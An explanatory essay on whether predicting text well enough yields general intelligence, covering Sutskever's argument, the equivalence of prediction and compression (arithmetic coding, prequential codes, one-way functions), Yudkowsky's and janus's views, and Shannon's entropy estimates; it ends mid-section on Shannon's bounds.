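# Prediction as compression and the argument that scaling prediction leads to general intelligence

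## The argument that predicting text well enough yields general intelligence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting what comes next in a stretch of text. According to the sufficiency argument, predicting human-generated data well enough is sufficient for general capability, meaning competence across the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. The reasoning is that what people write depends on what they know, want and see, so a system that predicts their writing accurately must have inferred these things in some form. If this is right, the way to build a generally intelligent machine is to keep improving a predictor.

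### How a language model learns

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), a set of notes for a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of them for the word "echidna". At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

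Counting how often words follow one another doesn't give good probabilities. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried a version of this in 1948. He opened a book at random, read until he met a given word, wrote down the word after it, then repeated the search with that new word. The result sounds like English for three or four words at a time but means nothing. Counting longer runs of words soon fails because most of them have never occurred. When Williamson wrote his notes, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna". A useful model has to assign sensible probabilities to sentences nobody has written, which a table of counts from past text can't do. Modern models use a transformer, a kind of neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters.

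Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, also known as cross-entropy. This is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of n tokens t₁ … tₙ:

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. The loss is 0.17 bits if the most likely token comes next and 6.6 bits if the least likely one does. To compare models that split text into different tokens, researchers divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes rather than the number of tokens, which gives bits per character or bits per byte.

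Even an ideal predictor has a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Its loss equals the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains even when the true probabilities are known. "Perfect prediction" therefore means assigning the true probability to each possible next word, not always guessing the next word correctly.

Training starts from random parameters and repeatedly changes them slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. Williamson describes a small transformer trained on Shakespeare and prompted with "To be or not" at several points in training. After 200 steps it produces noise. After 1,000 it produces words, including the name of a character from *Coriolanus*. By step 2,400 it continues with "to be some of you shall know", which resembles Shakespeare but doesn't make sense.

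Training a model to predict a large share of the internet's text is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues documents. Williamson compares the base model to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, liable to produce insults, lies and rambling about as often as its sources do. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent using worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

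### Sutskever's version

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist in 2023, made the best-known statement of the argument. That March, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the objection to him that a system that learns by predicting what people write might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, replying that if you ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, it may well extrapolate how such a person would act, even if nobody like that exists.

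When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, because a model cannot predict tokens well enough without understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The statistics of text result from people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and Sutskever argued that a learner could deduce all of these from next-token prediction. He expected the extrapolation to an imaginary genius to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

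Sutskever's favourite illustration is the last page of a mystery novel, where the detective is about to announce who did it and the next word is the name. He gave it in October 2022 on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), and again the following March to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, in a talk transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). A very good predictor would narrow the choice to two or three characters, and Sutskever thinks that nobody can do that without going deep into the story. If a reader has eight suspects and no idea which is guilty, each has a probability of 1/8, and encoding the culprit's name takes 3 bits. If following the plot leaves the reader torn evenly between the culprit and one other suspect, it takes 1 bit, which is 2 bits fewer.

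Sutskever called this an "intuitive argument", and it falls short of a proof because readers also guess culprits by convention, picking the guest nobody suspects or the character with oddly little to do. A model could learn the same conventions, or it might have been trained on a review that gives away the ending. Williamson gives an example where convention helps less. He takes a page from *Algebraic Geometry*, Robin Hartshorne's graduate textbook, and hides one symbol in a proof. Anyone used to mathematical prose can see that the symbol must stand for a point, and a reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be nearly certain which point. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding".

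That seems right for the hidden symbol. How much of ordinary text resembles it is less clear, and a good deal hangs on this.

### The four steps

Getting from "this network predicts text well" to "this network is generally capable" takes four steps, and each can fail while the others hold.

The equivalence step is the claim that predicting data well is the same as compressing it well. Sutskever relied on it when he told Huang that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". The step requires a way to turn probabilities into a short code, and a code back into probabilities, with almost no overhead, which a coding theorem provides. How well a model compresses data also depends on whether the total includes the bits needed to describe the model. The equivalence is the safest part of the argument. The detective example doesn't depend on it,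 but compression adds a mathematical theory of the best possible predictor.

The next step in the argument is that very good prediction of human data requires modelling the people and the world behind it. This is true only if nothing simpler can produce the final gains in accuracy. That is plausible for the symbol in the geometry proof but false for the next word of a form letter, which can be predicted by memorizing form letters. The step therefore depends on how accurate "very good" prediction has to be, and neither Sutskever nor Williamson gives a figure.

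The attainment step claims that training real networks at scale achieves ideal prediction, and does so by modelling rather than through shortcuts. For this to happen, the network must be able to represent the right model, training must find that model among all the other ways of lowering the loss, and there must be enough data and computing power to get that far. Sutskever acknowledged the gamble in a talk at Stanford, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023): "we want understanding, but we can optimize prediction". Understanding is hard to define, whereas prediction error is easy to measure and reduce. Whether reducing prediction error produces understanding is an empirical question about actual networks, which the detective novel thought experiment can't answer.

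The last step in the argument, usability, is that people can apply what the predictor has modelled to new tasks. A base model predicts how a random internet document with a given opening would continue. If the opening is a hard physics problem posted on a homework forum, a perfect predictor gives wrong answers substantial probability because forums contain many of them, even if the right answer could be recovered from something inside the model. Post-training has to close this gap between what the model has captured and what it outputs. Sutskever described post-training to Huang as telling the network what behaviour its developers want, rather than teaching it anything new.

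A further difficulty is that a model can learn to predict plausible sequences without accurately learning what each action leads to, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. A model could write a convincing account of a boiler repair and still be wrong about what happens when someone turns a particular valve.

Sutskever's imaginary genius also belongs under usability, and is probably the hardest case. Nobody has any text by this person, so the request is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model trained on. A low loss on existing text doesn't directly test how the model will do on such requests, and a good average score gives the least assurance there. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) offers a conjecture that, if true, weakens Sutskever's argument: compression is a proxy for intelligence only near the training distribution,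 while far from it intelligence consists in telling the correct continuation from plausible wrong ones.

### Three claims of different strength

"Well enough" can mean at least three things.

The perfect-predictor claim is that a perfect predictor of human text would be generally capable. Sutskever came close to this claim in a 2019 lecture, where he said that perfect prediction of the next word "would be the equivalent of understanding". Seabrook asked him about it in *The Next Word* (2019), and Sutskever explained that he had used "understanding" informally. He meant that a system that predicts well enough ought to understand, and that one that predicts less well will understand incompletely.

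That explanation is already close to the falling-loss claim, that ever lower loss brings ever more capability. He was firmer with Huang, saying that the more accurately a network predicts, the more faithfully it has learned about the world, and that the most important difference between GPT-4 and the earlier ChatGPT was a base model that predicted the next word better.

The pretraining-only claim is the strongest of the three: pretraining at a feasible scale, on data that exists, is enough by itself.

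Thought experiments can support the perfect-predictor claim, but they do little to support the falling-loss claim because they describe a perfect predictor and not what a model learns as its loss falls. If the mystery novel in the earlier example is 100,000 tokens long and solving the murder saves 2 bits, solving it lowers the average loss by only 0.00002 bits per token. Slightly better guesses about commas would lower it by more. The loss could fall for a long time through such gains while the murder stayed unsolved, and the perfect-predictor claim would still be true.

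The falling-loss claim needs measurements of loss and downstream performance (scores on tasks other than prediction) across many models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that found a strong linear relationship between how well models compress text and how they score on knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. But this result covers only the range of existing models, and it does not show that reducing loss far enough to produce general intelligence is feasible. Loss falls with scale according to power laws (the scaling laws), so each further reduction of the same size requires a larger increase in scale than the last. Sutskever himself told Patel that the supply of text would one day run out. He also called the link between next-word accuracy and reasoning "complicated".

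The claim that pretraining alone is enough should be tested on base models, but most people use systems that have been trained further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in initial training. A striking result from a current assistant is therefore weak evidence that pretraining alone would have been enough.

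It is not evidence against that either, since post-training may only bring out what the model learned in pretraining. An early case points this way. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, reports that GPT-4's base model scored 90 percent on an Advanced Placement microeconomics exam, against 77 percent after training on human feedback, and that the two versions scored about the same across a wide set of benchmarks. That round of post-training seems to have changed the model's style of response more than its knowledge. Later rounds of reinforcement learning are much more extensive, and we can't tell from the GPT-4 figures what they add.

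Counter-evidence has the same limits. A present-day base model's failure on a simple puzzle is some evidence against the pretraining-only claim but almost none against the perfect-predictor claim, since no one thinks that the model is a perfect predictor.

Even in 2023, Sutskever did not defend the pretraining-only claim. He told Patel that the approach would go very far but that this exact paradigm was "quite likely" not the final form of general AI. In November 2025, he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

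### Supporters and critics

Sutskever told Huang that OpenAI started with two big ideas, learning through compression and reinforcement learning. The link between compression and intelligence is older than OpenAI. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, traces the claim that good enough compression becomes understanding to Sutskever and to Marcus Hutter, who published a theory of universal intelligence in 2005. The paper also notes that philosophers who study understanding give compression little place in their accounts, which would be strange if compression and understanding were the same thing. *Beyond the Black Box*, however, describes the idea that effective compression can give rise to intelligence as a prevailing view among machine-learning researchers.

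Critics dispute different steps of the argument. In a 2023 paper quoted by The New Atlantis, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus held that language models are "incapable of understanding due to their lack of generative world models". A world model is an internal representation of the states and rules of whatever produced the data, so Marcus was denying the attainment step. According to Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun holds that general intelligence requires predicting learned representations instead of predicting token by token. Dubois finds this contrast between language models and world models too stark, and treats language models as a special case of world models in which the only possible action is to add a token.

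A more popular objection, though weaker than either of those, is that these systems "just" predict the next word. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers it with a comparison to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, even though people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. Prediction is likewise the goal that shaped the network, and knowing that goal doesn't tell us how the network works inside. This answers the "just", but a given network may still have learned only shallow tricks, and finding out requires examining it.

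## How a predictor becomes a compressor, and a compressor a predictor

Lossless compression replaces a file with a string of bits, ideally a shorter one, from which a program can rebuild the file exactly. No method can shorten every file, because there are 1,024 strings of ten bits and only 1,023 shorter strings. A method that shortens some files has to lengthen others. To save space on average, it must give its short codes to the files that are likely to turn up, which requires predicting which files those are.

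### Code lengths and probabilities

Shannon worked out in 1948 how far compression can go. Suppose that texts come from a source D, which produces each text x with probability D(x). The entropy of the source is

H(D) = −Σ D(x) log₂ D(x)

By Shannon's source coding theorem, the average code length can't fall below H(D) bits, and some code comes within one bit of that limit. The theorem applies to prefix-free codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each codeword ends.

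Codewords can't all be short, because a codeword of ℓ bits rules out every other codeword that starts with the same ℓ bits, which uses up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the available codes. These fractions can't add up to more than 1, and neither can the probabilities of different texts. Giving a text a 3-bit codeword therefore implicitly assigns it a probability of 1/8, and a text with probability p has an ideal code length of −log₂ p bits.

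### Arithmetic coding

There are too many possible texts to assign each one a codeword. Giving each symbol its own codeword is practical but wasteful, because each symbol then takes a whole number of bits. A symbol with probability 0.9 ideally takes about 0.15 bits but would need at least 1. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s in its practical form, avoids this waste by encoding the entire text as a single number between 0 and 1.

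Suppose a text has three symbols from an alphabet of eight, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the eight symbols in a fixed order, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps only the share of the symbol that comes first in the text, which might be the lower half, [0, 1/2). It then runs the model again with that symbol as context and divides [0, 1/2) in the same way. The second symbol's share is a quarter of this interval, for example [1/4, 3/8), and the third symbol's is an eighth of that, for example [21/64, 22/64).

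The final interval has a width of 1/64, which is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Its lower end, 21/64, is 0.010101 in binary, and every number that starts with those six digits lies inside the interval, so the coder outputs 010101. To decode it, the receiver runs the same model and checks where the number falls. It falls in the lower half, which gives the first symbol. The receiver then divides that half as the coder did to find the second symbol, and repeats the process for the rest. This works only if both sides compute identical probabilities.

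The three symbols take 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6. This is the loss from the previous section, summed over the text instead of averaged. A uniform guess over eight symbols gives each a probability of 1/8 and takes 9 bits, so the model's predictions save 3. Confident mistakes can add many bits. If the model had given the third symbol a probability of 1/1,024, the text would have taken 13 bits, 4 more than with uniform guessing.

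The interval in this example corresponds exactly to a six-digit binary number. Usually it doesn't, and the coder needs slightly more digits to specify a range that fits inside the interval. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) encode the string "AIXI", whose final interval runs from about 0.322 to 0.341. Its ideal length is 5.7 bits, and its code takes 7. The overhead never exceeds 2 bits, and the coder adds it only once, regardless of the text's length.

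### What a bad model costs

Now let M(x) be the probability that a model gives to the whole text x. Arithmetic coding uses at most −log₂ M(x) + 2 bits for it. Averaging over the texts that the source really produces gives

average code length ≤ H(D) + KL(D‖M) + 2

where KL(D‖M) = Σ D(x) log₂ (D(x)/M(x)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's excess loss, meaning the part of its loss that better predictions could remove. It's zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

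Suppose a source emits four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, independently each time. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per symbol. A model that assigns all four symbols equal probability needs 2 bits per symbol, 0.25 more than the entropy. Over 1,000 symbols, the code takes 1,750 bits because the source is unpredictable and another 250 because the model is wrong. The coder adds at most 2 bits to that total.

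So training a language model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress, apart from those 2 bits. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out that researchers can calculate a model's compression rate from its loss without building the encoder. Studies such as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which compares compression with benchmark scores, can therefore use a model's loss on a set of texts to measure how well it compresses them.

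### A text model that compresses images and sound

Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained on web pages, books and code. They used a gigabyte each of text, images and sound. The text was the start of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia, the file used in the Hutter Prize, a compression contest. The images were greyscale patches of photographs, and the sound came from audiobooks. They cut everything into pieces of 2,048 bytes and, without training Chinchilla any further, fed it the pixels and sound samples as if they were characters.

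The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. The standard compressors worked on whole files, which mostly improves their compression. The last column adds the model's size to that of the compressed text.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, model included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
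| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on sound, though both formats were designed for those jobs. (The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla rates of 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech, which are better than those in its results table.) The comparison makes Chinchilla look slightly better than it is. LZMA2, which isn't designed for images or sound, also narrowly beat both formats, which suggests that PNG and FLAC don't perform at their best on small grey patches and speech cut down to 8 bits per sample. Chinchilla still beat LZMA2 by a wide margin.

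The text result is harder to interpret, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and part of the 8.3 percent may be due to memorization. Memorization is less of a concern for the images and sound. The small transformer in the table, trained only on Wikipedia text, more than doubled the size of both. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's better results to in-context learning, in which a large model uses regularities in the earlier part of each piece to predict the rest, while its parameters stay fixed. This is some evidence that learning to predict text gives a model abilities it can use on other kinds of data. How much it helps is unclear, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and expecting recent patterns to continue would already give a fair amount of compression.

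The last column counts the model as part of the compressed output. At 2 bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it with the compressed Wikipedia file means sending 140 times the size of the original. The small transformer takes up about 6 megabytes and has the best result in the column. Delétang and colleagues found that each file size has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they save. If Chinchilla continued to compress similar text to 8.3 percent of its original size, it would overtake LZMA2 at about 950 gigabytes of text.

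### Two ways of charging for the model

The compressed size of a file has to include the bits needed to describe the model. Otherwise, a "model" that consists of a copy of the file would predict each symbol with probability 1 and compress the file to nothing. (The smallest possible total, over all programs that output the file, is the file's Kolmogorov complexity.) Counting the model matters less when the file is new to it, and the loss alone is then a fair measure of prediction. Supporting the claim that a model has found the structure in its own training data requires counting the model's bits, and there are two standard ways to do this.

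A two-part code does what the last column of the table does. Writers on the subject usually imagine a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice trains a model, sends Bob its parameters, then sends the data encoded with that model. The total is

length of the parameters + loss of the trained model on the data

A prequential code, also known as an online code, transmits data without sending the model's parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the principle to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. Alice and Bob agree in advance on an untrained network and an exact training procedure, including the random numbers it will use. Alice encodes the first block of data with the untrained network. Bob decodes it, and both train their copies of the network on it. Because they follow the same procedure on the same data, their copies still match, and Alice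 uses the improved network to encode the next block. At the end Bob has both the data and the trained model. The total code length is the sum of the losses on each block, measured before the network trained on it, plus a few kilobytes for the training program.

Whether a network compresses its training data can depend on how we count the bits. Suppose we train a 10-billion-parameter network on a billion tokens, about 32 billion bits of raw text. The loss averages 4 bits per token over the run and ends at 3. A two-part code needs 160 billion bits for the parameters and 3 billion for the text, about five times the size of the raw file. A prequential code for the same run needs 4 billion bits, an eighth of the raw file.

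Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured the difference on image classifiers. The task was to send the labels of a set of images to someone who already had the images. For CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, sending the labels without a model took 166,000 bits. A two-part code with 32-bit parameters took more than 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as much. Even in a network heavily compressed for storage, the parameters alone took 83 times as many bits as the labels. The prequential code took 45,300 bits, or 27 percent of the size without a model. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it took 2 percent.

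Raw parameter counts therefore greatly overstate how much a network has learned. Many different settings of the parameters would do equally well, and a two-part code with full-precision numbers uses bits to specify exactly one of them. The length of a prequential code depends on the mistakes the network makes during training, so the code is shorter when the network learns quickly. A large network can do worse than uniform guessing on the first few blocks because it overfits them. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR10 network was beating uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but took 5,000 to make up for its bad start. Decoding is also extremely slow, since Bob has to repeat the whole training run. This makes a prequential code impractical for sending files with a model like Chinchilla, but it measures what training achieved much better than a two-part code does.

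Either way of counting includes the model in the total, so it separates learning from memorizing, which a low final training loss does not. Blier and Ollivier consider images with labels assigned at random. A big enough network can memorize these labels and reach a training loss near zero. But a counting argument like the one about ten-bit strings shows that no code can be expected to shorten random labels, whatever model it uses, and that the chance of saving even a dozen bits is less than one in a thousand.

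The prequential total also gives a rough size for the model. In the example with a billion tokens, the trained network would encode the text in 3 billion bits, but the actual total was 4 billion. The extra bits, about 1 billion, were used while the network was learning, and they are the estimate of the model's size. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area between the training loss curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same estimate, read from an ordinary training run, but notes that it isn't rigorous, since every bit Alice sends encodes data, not parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) justifies part of the estimate by proving that when a network ends up fitting its training labels almost perfectly, the difference is on average at least as large as the number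 of bits needed to pick out the trained parameters from those that the same procedure could have produced with other labels.

### From a compressor back to a predictor

A compressor can in principle also serve as a predictor, because a code length of ℓ bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−ℓ). We can append each possible next symbol to a text, compress each version, and measure how much longer the output gets. A symbol that adds 1 bit gets a weight of 1/2, and one that adds 3 bits gets 1/8.

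Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip. They gave it most of a 2,000-byte passage about the House of Lords and sampled a continuation from the resulting probabilities. Gzip produced a jumble of letters and punctuation, while Chinchilla produced grammatical sentences about life peers. This is partly because gzip is a much weaker compressor, but the method also has a flaw. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) illustrate it with a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Code lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio between the two weights is always a power of two and can never be 3 to 2. The nearest possible ratio is 2 to 1, which adds about 0.014 bits of excess loss per symbol. Over a million symbols that is 14,000 bits, even if the compressor is within 2 bits of perfect on the entire file.

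Mazor and colleagues found a construction without this flaw, for compressors that preserve order. If one text comes before another alphabetically, its codeword must come before the other's codeword as well. They call such compressors monotone and prove two things in October 2026:

- From a predictor whose expected loss on a complete text is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a monotone compressor whose expected code length is within δ + 2 bits of it.
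- From a monotone compressor within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a predictor that is also within δ bits.

Both constructions are efficient, which here means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length.

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor. It lays texts out in alphabetical order along the interval from 0 to 1, so it preserves their order.

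A compressor can be turned into a predictor by feeding its decompressor bits chosen by coin flips. If a text has a codeword of ℓ bits, the flips begin with that codeword with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the decompressor outputs the text with at least that probability. A model that uses these output probabilities therefore has a loss on each text no greater than the text's code length. Rounding error doesn't build up, because the model assigns a probability to the whole text at once.

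The last step is to compute the probability of the next token, and here it matters whether the compressor preserves alphabetical order. All texts that begin with "the cat sat" are next to each other in alphabetical order, so if the compressor preserves that order, the strings of coin flips that decode to them also form a single unbroken block. We can measure the block by finding its two ends, repeatedly halving the search range for each. Dividing the length of the block for "the cat sat on" by the length of the block for "the cat sat" gives the probability that "on" comes next. If the compressor scrambles the order, the relevant strings could be scattered among an astronomical number of others, and there's no obvious way to count them.

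### One-way functions

Mazor and colleagues show that whether a cleverer construction could work for every compressor depends on a famous open question in cryptography.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. A computer does it instantly, but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. More exactly, a function f is one-way if a program can compute f(x) quickly, but no efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Modern cryptography relies on such functions. Most researchers believe they exist, but proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

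If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Mazor and colleagues use one to build a source that is easy to compress but hard to predict. The source stretches a random seed of 1,000 bits to 2,000 bits, then outputs the 2,000 bits followed by the seed. The compressor keeps only the seed, from which the decompressor can regenerate everything. This takes exactly 1,000 bits, which is the entropy, so the compression is optimal. A predictor must start with the 2,000 bits, which look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm. Its loss there is close to 2,000 bits at best, about twice the entropy, and the gap grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the seed came first, a predictor would lose 1,000 bits on it and could then compute the rest.

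If one-way functions don't exist, the compressor no longer has to be monotone. (Strictly, the theorem concerns a slightly weaker kind of function, which need only be hard to reverse at infinitely many input sizes.) Without such functions, a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby provides an efficient next-bit predictor for any source that a program can efficiently sample. Decoding coin flips is a way to sample, so any good compressor would yield a good predictor, up to a small error.

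One-way functions would also limit efficient compressors. Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proves that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficiently sampled source produces data that is hard, on average, to compress to nearly its shortest length. Most cryptographers think one-way functions exist. If they do, some data has structure that efficient compressors can't find, and some has structure that they can find but that doesn't help predict the next symbol.

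Every good predictor therefore gives a good compressor, and the claim that training a language model compresses its data relies only on this direction of the equivalence. The reverse holds for compressors that preserve order, including any language model with an arithmetic coder attached, but not for compressors in general. This affects arguments that start from the shortest possible description of human text and conclude that a good enough next-token predictor must find it too, because the counterexample has a very short description that no efficient left-to-right predictor can exploit.

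Mazor and colleagues built their source as a counterexample, and their theorem doesn't establish how much human writing resembles it. Encrypted messages do, but they make up very little of what people write. On ordinary prose, the gap between the best efficient compressor and the best efficient predictor could be tiny. Even so, Sutskever's remark that good compression must extract all the hidden secrets in the data needs a qualification. The compressor in the counterexample gets the secret by copying it from the end of the file, which doesn't help a predictor that has seen only the beginning.

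## What predicting human writing requires a model to know

Patel objected to Sutskever that a system that learns from human writing might match people but never surpass them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, answered the same objection in 2023. He argued that it rests on confusing imitating a text with predicting it. A predictor has to give high probability to the particular text that a particular writer produced, which can take more ability than the writer needed to produce it, since the writer only had to come up with some plausible text.

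### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a web page that lists the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, as in "8051, 83, 97". Whoever made the list only had to multiply two primes. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows, which is much harder when the primes are large. If the primes have 100 digits each, a model that can't factor the product has a loss of more than 300 bits on the first prime, while a model that can factor it has a loss of at most 1 bit, because it doesn't know which prime comes first.

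Ordinary writing also records the results of processes that are harder than writing. To predict the results section of a scientific paper from its methods section, a model has to anticipate the outcome of the experiment. News stories report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A writer may spend days on a paragraph, while a model has a fixed amount of computation for each token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because predicting which wrong answer a person will give to a sum requires knowing something about the person as well as the sum.

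Yudkowsky concluded that human ability is not the upper limit of the task, since a model that already predicted as well as the cleverest person could still lower its loss. He also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPT models train on is harder than being a human, so he thought it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as humans do.

A long reply on the EA Forum accepts that text prediction has no ceiling at human ability but disputes most of the rest of the argument. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will deliver next, as Astral Codex Ten also points out, and that task has no ceiling either. The reply gives the example of analysing data from the Large Hadron Collider, which requires a brain to predict the combined outcome of a huge number of particle collisions. It objects that the claim that text prediction is harder than being human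 compares a perfect score on one task with an ordinary score on the other. At ordinary scores neither is obviously harder, because people can't predict text as well as GPT-4 and GPT-4 couldn't do what people do with their senses. Yudkowsky agreed in the discussion that the general comparison would be false, and said he had meant only to rebut the claim that learning from human text limits a model to human ability.

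The reply's other objection is a stronger one against the modelling step. We can infer little from the best possible score on a task about how a system with limited resources will get its actual score. People would gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn almost nothing from this about how people think. A predictor with limited capacity does best to use it where it lowers the loss most per unit of capacity, which rules out factoring 200-digit numbers. One commenter illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that, so the difficulty of perfect play would be a poor guide to what the program can do.

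Yudkowsky's examples show that perfect prediction of human text would require superhuman ability, which is more than the sufficiency argument needs. Like the mystery novel example, they barely support the falling-loss claim.

### Predicting many authors at once

Text on the internet has millions of authors, and a model predicts their writing better if it can tell them apart. Suppose that half the people who answer questions on a forum are experts, who are right 90 percent of the time, and half are beginners, who are right 30 percent of the time. Without information about the writer, a model should give the right answer a probability of 60 percent. If an answer opens with a sentence that experts are eight times as likely as beginners to write, the chance that the writer is an expert rises from 1/2 to 8/9, and the probability of the right answer rises to 83 percent. A model needs some representation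 of different kinds of writer to make this adjustment, and some of the experts' knowledge to predict what they will say.

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous janus, develops this into a general account of language models. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. The model relates to the characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to physical objects. Just as the same laws govern rocks and people, the same model can continue a text by a fool or by a physicist. Better prediction doesn't make the characters any cleverer, since the model has to predict foolish writers accurately too. Astral Codex Ten retells a story from the essay in which a user got a poor answer from a GPT model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a better one.

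On this view, a predictor isn't limited to the ability of the best author in its training data, because it can combine what it learns from all the texts. Janus's main evidence is the Decision Transformer, a model that did well on reinforcement-learning tasks after training on random behaviour. This is a favourable case for the argument, because the training data included the score each sequence of actions earned, so users could ask for a high score. Human writing seldom comes with a reliable measure of quality.

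Janus also gives about the strongest version of the modelling step, arguing that if the loss on unseen text kept falling to its limit, the model would have to learn every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. Janus explicitly sets aside whether current methods could reach that limit.

Another comment under the EA Forum reply points out that a model that falls short of perfect prediction could use human reasoning in two different ways. Asked about an event in the news, it could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict how a person would reason about the outcome step by step. If the reasoning gives the better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. A perfect predictor would have almost no use for copying these steps, but the commenter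 thought it was the best way to use existing models for most economically valuable tasks.

### How much of English nobody could predict

How far a model is from perfect prediction depends on the entropy of text, which nobody knows exactly. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) made an influential estimate for text made up of 26 letters and the space. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would take 4.76 bits. Accounting for how often each one occurs lowers this to 4.03 bits, and using the frequencies of three-letter sequences lowers it to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he used English speakers as the predictors, because they know a great deal about these sequences even though they can't list what they know.

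Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, with as many guesses as each character required. In one passage of 102 characters, the person got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second. Writing down the number of guesses for each character turns the passage into a string of numbers, most of them 1. The string contains all the information in the passage, because an identical twin who would make the same guesses could use it to recover the text. Arithmetic coding similarly uses identical models to encode and decode text.

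The number of guesses doesn't determine the entropy exactly. Suppose a guesser is right the first time for 80 percent of letters and the second time for the other 20 percent. Every letter might be an 80–20 bet, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60 percent of the letters might be certain and the rest even bets between two possibilities, which gives an average of 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the two extremes always have this form. If qᵢ is the fraction of letters that an ideal guesser gets on the i-th guess, the entropy per letter F satisfies

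Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

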